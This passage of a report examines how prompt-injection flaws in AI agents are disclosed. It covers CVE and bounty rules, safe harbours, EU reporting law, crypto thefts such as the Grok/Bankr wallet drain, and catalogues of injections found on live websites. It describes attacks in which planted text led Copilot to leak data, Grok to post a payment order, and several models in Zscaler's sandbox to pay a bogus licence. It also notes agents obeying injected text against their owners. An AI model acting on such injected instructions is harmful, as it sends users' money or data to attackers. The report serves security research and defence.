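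Anthropic's dates rebut any suggestion that it took Guan's discovery without credit, but they don't resolve the complaint about users. The sandbox had been vulnerable for more than five months, since 20 October 2025, and according to Guan, Anthropic did not mention the repair in a CVE or in the release notes. Anyone who read the public code could have noticed the change, but most users had no reason to read it.

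An earlier flaw in the same sandbox did get a CVE, but Anthropic assigned it to a software library that Claude Code uses, not to Claude Code itself. Guan pointed out that most users have never heard of the library. A CVE therefore protects people only if it names the product they know they have, or if their scanner can detect that the product contains the library.

### EchoLeak, an injection with a CVE

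Microsoft handled an earlier injection flaw, EchoLeak, more openly. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that can read an employee's email and files. An outsider could email the employee hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot might read the email and send confidential information to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

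Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed the timeline of one report in *EchoLeak*. Researchers at Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft privately. Microsoft first tried to fix the flaw in the spring and completed the fix on its own servers in May. On 11 June, Microsoft published an advisory, CVE-2025-32711, and Aim Security published its research. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on them.

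More than four months passed between the report and publication. A strict 90-day deadline would have expired by 1 May at the latest, probably before the repair was complete. By waiting, Aim Security kept the method from thieves while it still worked, but the delay would have done harm if someone else had been using the flaw in the meantime. Reddy and Gujral conclude that coordinated disclosure prevented harm, but the absence of known attacks can't establish that, because nobody else may have found the flaw anyway.

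*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3, or critical, while the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue, scored it at 7.5, or high. A firm that repairs only critical flaws at once would have put off repairing EchoLeak if it used the database's score.

Microsoft announced in June 2024 that it would issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers didn't need to take any action. This policy explains the CVE for EchoLeak better than any technical difference between EchoLeak and Guan's attacks, one of which Anthropic rated critical. The policy also makes the silence over GitHub's agent look odd, because Microsoft owns GitHub.

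A notice about a hosted product can be useful even after the vendor has fixed the flaw. A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research when a user had connected it to Gmail. OpenAI received the report in June 2025 and fixed the flaw in early August. The stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and security software might have recorded nothing. In such a case, only the vendor can search properly for past attacks, and customers have to rely on it to report what it finds. The owner of a hosted payment agent can at least see a theft on a bank statement or a blockchain.

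### When an injection qualifies for a CVE

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign CVEs. Many are vendors, so the company that made the mistake often decides first whether to catalogue it. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm its confidentiality, integrity or availability. This version took effect on 25 August 2026, after the decisions about Guan's reports, but it helps explain why injections are hard to classify.

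An injection that makes an agent pay a thief clearly causes harm, but the weakness in the product is harder to identify. Under CVE rule 4.1.6, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability. Injection detectors and a model's training against injection are both imperfect in this sense. If every successful rewording received its own CVE, the catalogue would fill with entries that no vendor could close.

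Under other rules, however, CNAs should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, especially if the settings allow direct exploitation or behave in ways users would not expect. They may make an exception for defaults that are well documented and widely known. They should not count an authorised user's changes to the defaults as vulnerabilities if the effects are well documented. If a vendor decides that its own product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree.

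The table applies these rules to Billwren, the imaginary agent that pays invoices. In each case, a thief's invoice leads Billwren to pay the thief.

| Why the theft succeeds | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A newly worded invoice gets past a reasonably good injection detector | No CVE |
| Billwren pays new suppliers without approval by default, and the documentation does not mention it | CVE for an insecure default |
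| The owner has turned off approval despite a clear warning | No CVE |
| A programming error lets an unlisted account pass the check on approved suppliers | CVE for an ordinary software flaw |

The victim loses the same amount in each case. An owner who relies on a scanner hears about only the second and fourth, although the first may be the most common.

Guan's reports fall between the first two rows. A company could argue that Guan had only found a wording that got past the model's defences. But Guan's diagnosis was that the agents had more tools than they needed, which is a fault in the product's design or default settings. If that is right, the case for a CVE is strong. The warning in Anthropic's documentation is a weak defence for the period before Guan's report, because the company updated it in response to that report.

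EchoLeak is easier to classify because, besides deceiving the model, it got past specific protections that should have stopped Copilot from sending data to an outsider, and Microsoft could repair those. The CVEs that Google and Anthropic issued in June 2026 likewise concern rules in the software around the model. An injection is therefore most likely to get a CVE when the finder can identify a boundary that the software should have enforced. For a payment agent, a report that the software let the model pay an unapproved account is more likely to get one than a report that the model accepted a false invoice, even if both come from the same test.

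The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe a draft playbook meant to clarify when AI flaws, including prompt injection, should receive CVEs. The working group behind it thinks most problems arise in the applications built on models, not in the models themselves. CWE, a companion catalogue of weakness types, has an entry for improper handling of text that goes into a model's prompt. According to its guidance, indirect injection may have a different root cause, such as using a source the developer should not have trusted.

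Finders can seek a CVE elsewhere if a vendor refuses to assign one. A CNA must let finders request a CVE without agreeing to terms that restrict the work of assigning and publishing it. If it doesn't, it loses its right to decide first, and the finder can go to another CNA. A CNA of last resort can also assign a CVE when the vendor declines. Going to another CNA takes persistence, and one that does not know the product may find it hard to judge whether the flaw is real.

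#### The growing number of reports

The number and quality of reports give companies and catalogues a practical reason to be selective. Jerry Gamblin, then an engineer at Cisco, forecast 70,135 new CVEs for 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). The CVE Program (2026) published notes from a July forum on AI and vulnerability discovery, for which more than 700 people registered. Participants complained of duplicates, false positives and flaws that an AI system had invented. Ken Williams of Broadcom said that firms may find a flaw themselves and then receive an outside report of it months later.

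Gamblin told the forum that the growing catalogue of CVEs is not a catastrophe, because a CVE is only a name for a flaw and few flaws need urgent action. His argument supports assigning CVEs to more injections, since a vendor can do so and still tell customers that a flaw is a low priority.

AI companies may come to follow the usual practice more closely. While at CISA, Lindsey Cerkovnik called for them to take a larger part in the CVE Program, and has since joined Anthropic as head of vulnerability disclosure.

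### What bounty programmes accept and allow

A bounty programme's terms determine which injections reach the vendor and what the finder may publish afterwards. The large AI companies generally exclude jailbreaks, in which users get a model to produce forbidden text for themselves. They are more willing to accept injections that let an outsider harm someone else.

Google opened a bug bounty program for its AI products in October 2025. The program pays for attacks that change a victim's account or data and for leaks of private information, so an indirect injection that made a Google agent buy something would probably qualify. Microsoft grades injections by their effect and by how much the victim has to do for them to work. It reserves its highest rating for attacks, such as EchoLeak, that expose another user's data or misuse that user's privileges without the user clicking anything.

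OpenAI opened a separate bounty for safety problems in March 2026. It covers attacks in which text from a third party takes over a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. The attack has to work at least half the time. This requirement saves OpenAI from investigating accidents, but it is a poor test for theft. An injection that works once in 100 attempts would not qualify, yet it would produce about 100 thefts if 10,000 agents read the page containing it. A better threshold for payment agents would be based on the success rate multiplied by the number of agents exposed and the amount each can spend.

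Anthropic and Coinbase both take reports through HackerOne. Anthropic accepted Guan's injection but asked for proof that it could steal something valuable. Coinbase accepted the AgentKit report based on a simple demonstration. A finder who wants a report taken seriously should therefore show the harm, ideally with a small payment between two accounts that the finder owns.

The rules on publication differ more. Google asks for reasonable advance notice. OpenAI's general bounty requires finders to keep the details confidential until its security team authorises their release, which the team aims to do within 90 days. Microsoft's bounty rules let a finder describe a flaw in general terms once the company has fixed it, but the finder must wait another 30 days before publishing exploit code or other details that would help attackers.

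Microsoft's distinction is sensible for ordinary software, but with prompt injection it is hard to tell when the 30 days start. If a vendor considers the flaw a permanent limitation, it may never announce a repair, and a finder who follows such terms literally could never publish. If the vendor counts a minor change to the prompt as the repair, the finder may be free to release a payload that still works after slight rewording. A fixed date for publishing the attack pattern would avoid the first problem. The finder could avoid the second by testing reworded versions of a payload before releasing it.

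Small bounties give vendors less influence over when finders publish, because someone who would lose only $100 by publishing early has little financial reason to wait. Guan still waited about six months after the first report to Anthropic, so professional norms and reputation evidently matter too.

### Safe harbours and shared reports

Researchers who test AI systems may break the terms of service by trying to make a model misbehave. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argue that the fear of lawsuits and account suspensions discourages useful research. They propose a legal safe harbour, in which a company promises not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow its disclosure rules, and a technical safe harbour, in which it promises not to close their accounts. Companies could have independent reviewers approve researchers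 beforehand, or restore suspended accounts through a fair appeals process.

The proposal bases protection on what people do, which limits the danger that thieves will escape punishment by calling themselves researchers. It would cover someone who tests on their own account, takes no one else's money and reports the result promptly. A company might still find it hard to tell a researcher from a thief while a test is under way, which is an argument for approval in advance when tests involve real payments.

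A safe harbour from one company covers only part of a payment agent. Suppose a researcher tests an agent that uses Anthropic's model, Coinbase's wallet and a shop's website. Anthropic can promise to leave the researcher's account open, but that promise doesn't bind Coinbase's fraud department, the shop or a prosecutor. The researcher also needs permission from Coinbase and the shop, or a test environment that doesn't involve them.

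In a second paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues add two proposals to the safe harbour. The first is a standard form for reporting AI flaws, covering the system and version, how to reproduce the problem, how often it occurs, whom it could harm and which policy it violates. The second is a coordination centre that would pass a report to every developer whose system might share the flaw.

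The form would improve reports about injection because success often varies from one attempt to the next. If x402warden's AgentKit report had also stated whether the injection worked from a web page and how often, Coinbase and other readers would have had less to argue about. However, the form takes time to complete, and an AI system can fill one in for a flaw that does not exist. The July forum's complaints suggest that recipients would also need a reproducible test.

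The coordination centre addresses the problem that Guan faced. His team had one attack pattern and three vendors to contact, and he suspected that agents from other companies were vulnerable too. A centre could have warned those companies before April. CERT/CC already does similar work for software, but it has to know which products share a weakness, and nearly every agent that reads outside text could share a weakness to prompt injection.

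Wider sharing also makes leaks more likely. If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking a payload, the chance of at least one leak among 20 recipients would be 18%. The centre could reduce the risk by sending the attack pattern to everyone and the payload only to those who need it for testing. Companies might also object that sharing a report reveals their weaknesses to competitors, and would want a say in when the centre passes it on.

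Parts of these proposals have made progress. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts reports of agent hijacking that older security programmes might have rejected, and in January 2026 HackerOne published a model safe harbour for AI research that companies can choose to adopt. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption that would have protected AI safety researchers from one part of copyright law, so US researchers still depend largely on each company's promises.

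### Reports to authorities

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. The reports go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, rather than to the public.

If Billwren's maker learns at nine on Monday morning of a theft through a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning by nine on Tuesday and a fuller notification by nine on Thursday. It must send a final report within 14 days after a remedy becomes available. With prompt injection, it can be unclear what counts as a remedy. A new approval step that stops most thefts probably counts, even if the model remains easy to deceive.

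Neither Guan's tests nor EchoLeak would have triggered this duty, because the Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious person has exploited the flaw. The Act's definition of a vulnerability is broad and has no exception like the CVE rule on imperfect defences. An injection that never received a CVE could therefore become reportable once thieves used it. Purely online services may fall outside the Act, though it covers remote processing that a product needs to work.

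The authorities can keep what they learn confidential, and may delay passing it to their counterparts in other countries if wider circulation would be dangerous. The manufacturer must separately tell affected users about the flaw and any steps they can take. If it doesn't do so in time, the national team can inform them instead. None of these rules requires anyone to publish an attack pattern or payload.

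From December 2027, a manufacturer that has released a security update will also have to disclose the flaw publicly, stating the affected product, the severity and the remedy. It may wait until users have had a chance to install the update if publishing earlier would do more harm than good. For products under the Act, the requirement will end most permanent quiet fixes. The announcement corresponds to the first three of the six levels of detail.

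Banks, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges in the EU have had a different duty since January 2025, under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). They must report major computer-related incidents to their financial regulator. They must send the first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An update is due within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month of the update.

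Under DORA, whether an incident is major depends more on its size than on the flaw behind it, with criteria such as the number of customers affected, the length of the disruption and whether the cost exceeds €100,000. One injection that stole €200,000 through a bank's own assistant could well qualify, but the same amount stolen in a thousand thefts of €200 through agents that customers run themselves might not. Each customer's bank would see a few small payments that its systems had processed correctly, and no single firm would have a major incident to report.

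Regulators that receive several such reports may recognise a common method before any one firm does. Customers do not see those reports, but DORA requires a firm to tell its clients when a major incident affects their financial interests and what it has done to limit the damage. That notice helps the affected firm's clients but does not warn owners of similar agents at other banks.

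## Thefts that made the method public: Nomad and the Grok-linked wallet

A public blockchain is a shared record of transactions that anyone can read, including the sending and receiving addresses, the amount and any data the sender attached. Nobody can keep a theft on it confidential, as regulators can with a bank's report of a theft. People may therefore learn of the theft almost at once, before any researcher or vendor has decided how much to disclose.

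How much a theft reveals depends on the attack. If a thief exploits a program that runs on the blockchain, the public record contains the working attack, which is the highest of the six levels of detail. If a thief deceives a payment agent, the record contains only the payment. Defenders can block the address that received the money, but neither they nor other thieves can see the text that deceived the agent unless it was public.

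### Nomad and its copycats

Nomad was a bridge, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains, and it held a pool of users' deposits. On 1 August 2022, thieves began to empty the pool through a flaw in Nomad's code. *The Nomad Bridge Hack* (Behnke, 2022) counts 960 transactions and 1,175 withdrawals by hundreds of wallets. Within hours, the deposits fell from $190.7 million to $1,794.

Coinbase analysed the addresses that took money from the Nomad bridge and concluded that over 88% of them probably belonged to people who had copied the first thieves' code. These copycats took $88 million (Malwa, 2022, *'Copycats' Stole $88M During Nomad Exploit by Copying Attacker's Code*). Other large bridge thefts had involved far fewer people. Forkast notes that investigators traced the attacks on the Ronin and Harmony Horizon bridges to one or two groups that North Korea probably supported.

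Coinbase counted about seven addresses that copied the attack for every one that didn't. The copying addresses took 46% of the money, so on average each got about an eighth as much as an address that didn't copy. One person can use many addresses, so these ratios don't describe individual thieves, but they suggest that a working payload attracts many people who would never have found the flaw themselves.

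The copying may have added less than $88 million to the loss. Nomad held a fixed sum, and the first thieves might have taken all of it if nobody had joined in. The copycats increased the loss only if Nomad would otherwise have had time to stop the withdrawals. Copying could do more harm with payment agents because each owner has a separate wallet, so a second thief can rob owners whom the first would never have reached.

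Copying the attack also saved some of Nomad's money, because some of the people who emptied the bridge were white hats, or well-meaning hackers, who took deposits to keep them from the thieves.

### Rescue, bounties and a safe harbour

Forkast reported that a security firm had found at least six white hats among the addresses, and that Nomad was setting up an address where they could return the money. *Safe Harbor* (2024), by the Security Alliance, a non-profit group of cryptocurrency security specialists, gives the total loss as $186 million and the amount Nomad eventually recovered from white hats as $38.8 million, or about 21%.

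Nomad also offered a bounty for returned funds. Ledger, which makes cryptocurrency wallets, reports that 17% of the stolen money came back within six days of the offer, and that Nomad had recovered $38 million by 11 November. That is a fifth of the total. Ledger calls it "about 43% of stolen funds", perhaps because it divided by the $88 million that the copycats took.

Offering a bounty after a theft gives frightened thieves a reason to return most of the money, but it also lets a thief steal first and decide later whether to be a white hat. Honest rescuers, meanwhile, look like thieves until they return the money. The Security Alliance says many skilled people stayed out of the Nomad rescue because their employers prohibited it or they were unsure whether it was legal.

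Some of the group's early members had helped Nomad recover its funds. After more than a year of work, the group published the final draft of a safe harbour agreement in February 2024 and invited comments for a month. Under the agreement, the operator of a cryptocurrency service gives white hats permission in advance to take its funds during an attack. Security Alliance's *Safe Harbor for Whitehats* sets two main conditions, that someone is already exploiting the flaw and that the white hat sends the money to an address the operator has chosen. The permission also covers automated trading programs that can detect a thief's transaction and get their own processed first.

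A hacker who takes funds through a flaw that nobody is exploiting gets no protection, so coordinated disclosure remains the rule while a flaw is secret. Even during an attack, the group tells anyone with time to read its explanation to disclose the flaw responsibly and contact its emergency hotline, SEAL 911. Volunteers vetted by the group run the hotline, and anyone who finds a flaw but does not know whom to warn can also ask them for help.

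Operators set the reward in advance, so there is less to negotiate during an emergency. Lido, a cryptocurrency service that has adopted the agreement, offers each white hat 10% of the amount they recover, up to $2 million. Operators on several blockchains adopted the agreement in its first year, according to Security Alliance's *SEAL Whitehat Safe Harbor First Birthday*.

The Security Alliance's agreement protects people who take someone else's money in an emergency, whereas the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed for AI research would protect people who test a system in good faith. The agreement would be difficult to extend to payment agents, because a rescuer would have to deceive strangers' agents into sending the owners' money away, and each owner would have to agree beforehand. If the wallet provider can pause payments, doing so would be quicker and would not require anyone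 to repeat the attack.

### The Grok-linked wallet

Bankr is a trading bot that takes orders in ordinary language, including through posts on X. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, which is how Grok got one. In a statement quoted in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr said that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, and that Bankr does not hold the keys. Bankr's pseudonymous founder, 0xDeployer, said that nobody at xAI, the company behind Grok, administered the wallet.

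#### A smaller theft in 2025

On 7 March 2025, an X user asked Grok to name a new cryptocurrency token. Peaster (2025), in *The Bankr $DRB Surge*, recounts that Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and the user had Bankr create it. The token became popular, and Grok's wallet collected trading fees as its creator. Later that day, a user manipulated Grok into sending away about 4 ETH of those fees, worth roughly $8,000 at that month's prices. (ETH is the currency of the Ethereum blockchain.)

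Bankr soon stopped responding to Grok. 0xDeployer announced that this was to protect Grok's future fees. Coinlive's *Bankrbot blocks Grok after it accidentally launches 17 memecoins* instead presents the block as a way to stop Grok from creating tokens by accident, but also quotes the founder as saying that Grok was not designed to safeguard its funds. By 14 March, the wallet had received more than $600,000 in further fees.

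From then on, anyone who followed the story knew that people could talk Grok into making payments and that its wallet was worth robbing. While the block was in place, this publicity did little harm, and the case was a good example of a public theft leading to a quick repair after a small loss.

#### The theft of 4 May 2026

Almost fourteen months later, an attacker's message on X led Grok to publicly post a payment instruction. Bankr executed it and sent 3 billion DRB to the attacker. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the attacker had reportedly expanded the wallet's permissions beforehand. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them, and that the attacker's X profile disappeared within minutes of the transfer.

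The attack used a prompt injection that passed through one AI system to reach another. Grok only had to repeat text in public, which chatbots do routinely. Bankr then treated that text as an order from the wallet's owner.

Both outlets report 0xDeployer's explanation that an earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored Grok's replies to prevent injections from passing between language models, and that Bankr's developers did not carry this safeguard over when they rewrote the agent. Neither outlet says when the rewrite happened, so it is unclear how long the wallet was exposed or whether the thief had noticed that Bankr was answering Grok again.

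Bankr could probably have caught the omission by testing the new version against the 2025 attack before releasing it. Outsiders could also have checked from time to time whether the old attack worked again, since they knew from the 2025 publicity which weakness to look for.

#### How much the thief took

The public blockchain shows that the thief took 3 billion tokens, but estimates of their value range from about $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto puts the loss at roughly $150,000 but also says the tokens were worth nearly $174,000 at the time of the transfer. AMBCrypto's *AI-linked wallet drained via prompt injection in Bankr exploit* gives a range of $155,000 to $180,000, and CryptoSlate gives $155,000 to $200,000. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* gives $200,000.

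The range corresponds to prices between 0.005 and 0.0067 cents per token, so a small change in price is enough to explain it. The price at the time of the transfer can also differ from what the thief received. Anyone who sells billions of tokens at once is likely to push the price down, especially if few people are buying.

0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had come back and that Bankr would discuss the other 20% with the DRB community. CryptoSlate mentions reports that the attacker kept part of the money as an informal bug bounty. The DRB Task Force, a group that disputed Bankr's version of events, called the case outright theft. It said the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community obtained the attacker's personal details. If so, the recovery depended on the attacker failing to stay anonymous, which other victims cannot count on.

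The remaining 20% would be worth $30,000 to $40,000, at least 15 times what Coinbase paid x402warden for reporting the AgentKit flaw. As a share of the money, it is twice the reward Lido offers. Letting the attacker keep it would make stealing and then negotiating more profitable than reporting a flaw. The attacker would not have qualified for Lido's reward anyway, because nobody else was attacking the wallet and there was nothing to rescue.

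#### What Bankr changed

Bankr put a stronger block on Grok's account. 0xDeployer also pointed owners to three optional controls: restricting the IP addresses from which a program may use their Bankr key, limiting what the key allows, and stopping Bankr from acting on replies on X. CryptoSlate describes these controls as already available, while BeInCrypto says Bankr has introduced them.

Optional controls would not have protected Grok's wallet, because nobody was administering it to turn them on. The block needs no action by an owner, but it covers only Grok. People who link a different chatbot to a Bankr wallet still have to choose their own settings. A spending limit or a list of approved recipients, if set, could have reduced or prevented the loss even though Grok was deceived.

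#### Why nobody seems to have copied it

None of these reports describes a copycat. Grok's wallet was an unusual target because it held a lot of money, responded to a chatbot that answers strangers in public, and had no administrator. After Bankr restored the block, thieves had to find another agent with a similar weakness.

The thief's payload was also harder to copy than Nomad's. Somebody deleted the X post that contained it, and CryptoSlate could not examine it. But news reports soon described how the attacker had disguised the instruction, so the deletion probably did little to stop a skilled thief from copying it.

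Copying would be hard to detect, however. Coinbase could identify Nomad's copycats because the blockchain showed the code they used. When an injection makes an agent pay a thief, the blockchain shows an ordinary payment. Unless the owner notices and complains, an investigator cannot tell it from a payment the owner wanted.

### Losses credited to the wrong attack

Secondary accounts also disagree about what happened to Grok's wallet. Spark's *AI Wallets Under Attack* (2026) says that Grok carried out the transfer through a direct connection to the wallet. Bankr says that Grok only issued the instruction and that Bankr's agent had lost its safeguard. A reader of Spark's version would expect xAI, rather than Bankr, to fix the problem.

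QuillAudits' *The Quill Sentinel May 2026* (2026) lists a $170,000 loss at Bankr among that month's thefts through compromised keys. The amount fits the Grok theft, but that theft used prompt injection, so the newsletter either misclassified it or recorded a separate theft.

#### AIXBT

AIXBT is an AI bot that comments on cryptocurrency markets. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, it lost 55.5 ETH, worth about $106,200, on 18 March 2025. The attacker reportedly broke into the dashboard that controlled the bot and queued two fraudulent prompts. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that the bot's maintainer gave the same explanation, paused the dashboard and moved the keys. The Block was not certain of the cause and said it might have been a scam.

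The security vendor PointGuard AI has two entries that seem to concern this theft. *AI Trading Bot Manipulated Into Six-Figure Loss* names AIXBT but contradicts the maintainer, saying that nobody breached the system and that the attackers deceived the bot with repeated messages from outside. *ElizaOS AI Agent Tricked Into Sending 55 ETH* attributes a loss of the same size to false memories in an ElizaOS agent.

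The ElizaOS entry is probably a second account of the AIXBT theft, combined with news about the study by Patlan and colleagues. The amounts match, and the study reported the researchers' own tests, not a theft of 55 ETH. There is also no good evidence that AIXBT used ElizaOS. OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) connects AIXBT with Virtuals Protocol, a different platform for AI agents.

The OECD's summary, which an AI system wrote, mentions both the unauthorised access to the dashboard and the "malicious prompts" that triggered the transfer. Both details can be correct, but readers could easily take "prompts" to mean a prompt injection in material the bot read. If the maintainer is right, the attacker had the operator's controls, and the bot obeyed a channel it was supposed to obey. In that case, training the model to distrust strangers' text would not have prevented the theft, but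 better protection of the dashboard would have.

#### Step Finance

Spark makes the much larger claim that attackers stole more than $40 million from AI trading agents in January 2026 by planting false memories. It identifies the main incident as the theft from Step Finance, which provided tools for managing cryptocurrency on the Solana blockchain.

Step Finance, however, said that thieves took about $40 million from its treasury on 31 January after compromising its executives' devices, as Greig reports in *Crypto platform Step Finance shutting down after $40 million theft*. Greig's report does not mention an AI agent. *Explained*, an analysis by the blockchain security firm Halborn, suggests that the attackers either got the private keys or used malware to trick the executives into approving transactions.

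Spark's figures show that its account describes the same theft. Tom's Hardware's *$40 million worth of crypto stolen from Step Finance* reports that the security company CertiK counted 261,854 SOL, Solana's currency, among the stolen funds, and Spark gives "over 261,000 SOL". Spark also says that $4.7 million was recovered, which is the sum of the $3.7 million and $1 million in Greig's report.

Other details in Spark's version do not make sense. It names SolanaFloor as one of the affected platforms, but SolanaFloor was a news site associated with Step Finance. It also says an investigation, which it does not identify, found that 45.6% of the affected teams shared API keys. That percentage requires at least 57 teams, but Spark names only three platforms. No primary source appears to support the claim that false memories caused the theft.

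Noda (2026), in *The $45M AI Agent Exploit That Changed DeFi Security Forever*, calls the Step Finance theft an "AI-assisted breach" and blames agents with excessive permissions. The article is mainly about a separate $45 million theft, in which attackers supposedly manipulated the price data that AI trading agents relied on. Noda does not name the agents or the services that lost money, or identify any transactions. Spark also gives a total of about $45 million, but for Step Finance and the platforms Spark groups with it, so the two articles attribute the same figure to different causes.

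#### How the errors affect the argument over publication

Spark's table of incidents gives dollar amounts for three losses: about $45 million for the Step Finance group, $500,000 from another wallet and $150,000 from Grok's. Step Finance accounts for almost 99% of the total. In the $500,000 case, a compromised service between an application and its language model exposed a private key, so no agent was deceived there either. Of the three, only the loss from Grok's wallet came from prompt injection, and most of that money was reportedly recovered.

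The mistakes can also make publication look more dangerous than it was. AIXBT lost 55 ETH three days before Patlan and colleagues published their ElizaOS attacks on 21 March 2025, but a reader who trusted PointGuard's entry might blame the paper for the loss. Spark's account might lead a reader to conclude that thieves used the published method to steal $40 million ten months later.

Neither AIXBT nor Step Finance is good evidence that thieves have used stored-memory injection. The same errors could support the opposite conclusion, that publishing another such attack would teach thieves little because they were already stealing millions this way.

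The better-documented cases are the two thefts from Grok's wallet, in March 2025 and May 2026. They show that thieves will use prompt injection to take money when they find a suitable target. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens or how much publication increases it. These thefts came to light partly because Grok and Bankr operate in public.

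## Published catalogues of injections found on live websites

An attacker who plants an injection on a public website also exposes it to any security company that scans the web. Four companies published collections of such injections in 2026. The first was *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Google published its collection on its security blog in April. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, written for the security company Forcepoint, appeared the same week. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* came out in July.

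| | Data source | Cases | Attempts to obtain payments | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | Its own telemetry | 13 described, no total | Four | 16 web addresses, three payment links, attack patterns, screenshots of payloads | Detection rules |
| Google | Common Crawl, a public archive of the web | No count | None mentioned | Attack patterns, a few screenshots | List of sites, number of injections |
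| Forcepoint | Its own telemetry and searches | Ten sites | Two | Ten domains, four search phrases, screenshots of payloads | List of payment accounts |
| Zscaler | Malicious sites it had observed | Two campaigns, 11 sites | One campaign, ten sites | The sites, a wallet address, names of vulnerable models, screenshots | Detection rule |

### What the companies found

Unit 42 drew its cases from telemetry, the data that a company's security products send back. In four of the 13 cases, the attacker tried to make an agent pay for a subscription, make a donation, buy a pair of running shoes or transfer $5,000 through PayPal. Attempts at unauthorised payments made up 6.2% of injections in the telemetry, but Unit 42 doesn't give the total, so the number of attempts is unknown. The largest group, at 28.6%, was meant only to make an AI system produce irrelevant output.

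Google searched an archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. It looked for well-known injection phrases, used its Gemini model to judge whether each passage was out of place, and had people check the results. Most of the remaining passages were pranks, advice to AI summarisers, self-promotion by businesses and attempts to keep AI agents away. A few injections were meant to steal data, and others were meant to make an agent delete files.

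One of Sewani's ten sites contained the $5,000 request that Unit 42 had already found, and another contained a request for a donation through Stripe. Sewani calls everyone who wrote an injection an attacker, but some of the ten look like jokes or advertising. One was a request for a poem, and another was a request that AI summaries credit the site's owner by name.

Zscaler traced ten sites to one operator, including the running-shoe page on Unit 42's list. The eleventh site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency investments, and contained text telling AI systems to recommend it as the real DeBank. Without the duplicates, no more than five operators seem to be behind the payment attempts in all these reports.

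### How common live injections are

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) provides the count that the companies left out. The researchers searched 1.2 billion pages from the October 2025 edition of the archive that Google used, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. The true figure is higher, because they searched for known phrases and could miss other wordings and languages. The sites' own operators had placed 81% of the injections.

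The researchers added more injections from two other sources, for a total of 15,387, and sorted them by purpose. Many tried to disrupt AI systems or stop them from reusing a site's content. None of the categories covers payments, which may be partly because the researchers searched for a list of phrases. One page in Zscaler's payment campaign presented the purchase as a routine step for a software developer, and an injection written that way may work without any of those phrases.

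#### The 32% rise

Google repeated its search on several editions of the archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. The four catalogues came out later, so they did not cause the rise. Unit 42 had described one case in December, a scam advertisement, but Google does not link the rise to any publication.

How much the rise matters depends on the number of injections, which Google does not report. A 32% rise could easily be chance if the count went from 25 to 33, but not if it went from 2,500 to 3,300. Even a large count can mislead if it counts pages, because one person may control thousands of them. Khodayari and colleagues found one wording on 1,463 pages of two sites. If the owner of such a site added an injection to every page, that alone could account for much of a 32% rise.

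Khodayari and colleagues also checked older copies of their pages. The injection was already present in 66% of the copies from a year earlier, 77% of those from six months earlier and 93% of those from three months earlier. The researchers started with pages that had an injection in October 2025, so they could not count any injections that owners had removed before then. The percentages would therefore rise even if the total number of injections never changed.

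### Zscaler's test

Of the four companies, only Zscaler tested whether an injection from a live site would make an agent pay. The site imitated documentation for a Python library and listed a $3 licence as a requirement for developers, payable by card or with about 0.0012 ETH. The page offered this worthless licence to human visitors too, and included further instructions for AI agents.

Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments. Its instructions were to help developers with coding problems and to decide for itself which tools to use. The test used a sandbox with no real money, and the agent had no spending limit. Zscaler ran the agent with 26 language models, and four made the payment: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two Llama models (3.2 90B Vision Instruct and 3.3 70B Instruct).

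Zscaler left out the spending limit to measure the greatest possible exposure, but a limit would probably not have stopped the $3 payment, which is within Stripe's default of $100 a month for coding agents. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, suspects that the operator chose amounts of $1 to $5 to stay under such limits and avoid fraud alerts, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. The operator asked for more for the running shoes, which cost $45. A $100 cap would have stopped the $5,000 request that Unit 42 found.

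Banker recommends that a person approve every payment an agent makes. In this case, approval is better protection than a cap, but it can still fail because the page was also designed to convince people. A developer who believes the library needs a licence may approve the purchase.

The post does not state how many times each model was tested. A model that pays in one attempt out of ten has a 90% chance of passing a single trial, so the other 22 models may not be safe. The result is also based on only one page and one set of instructions.

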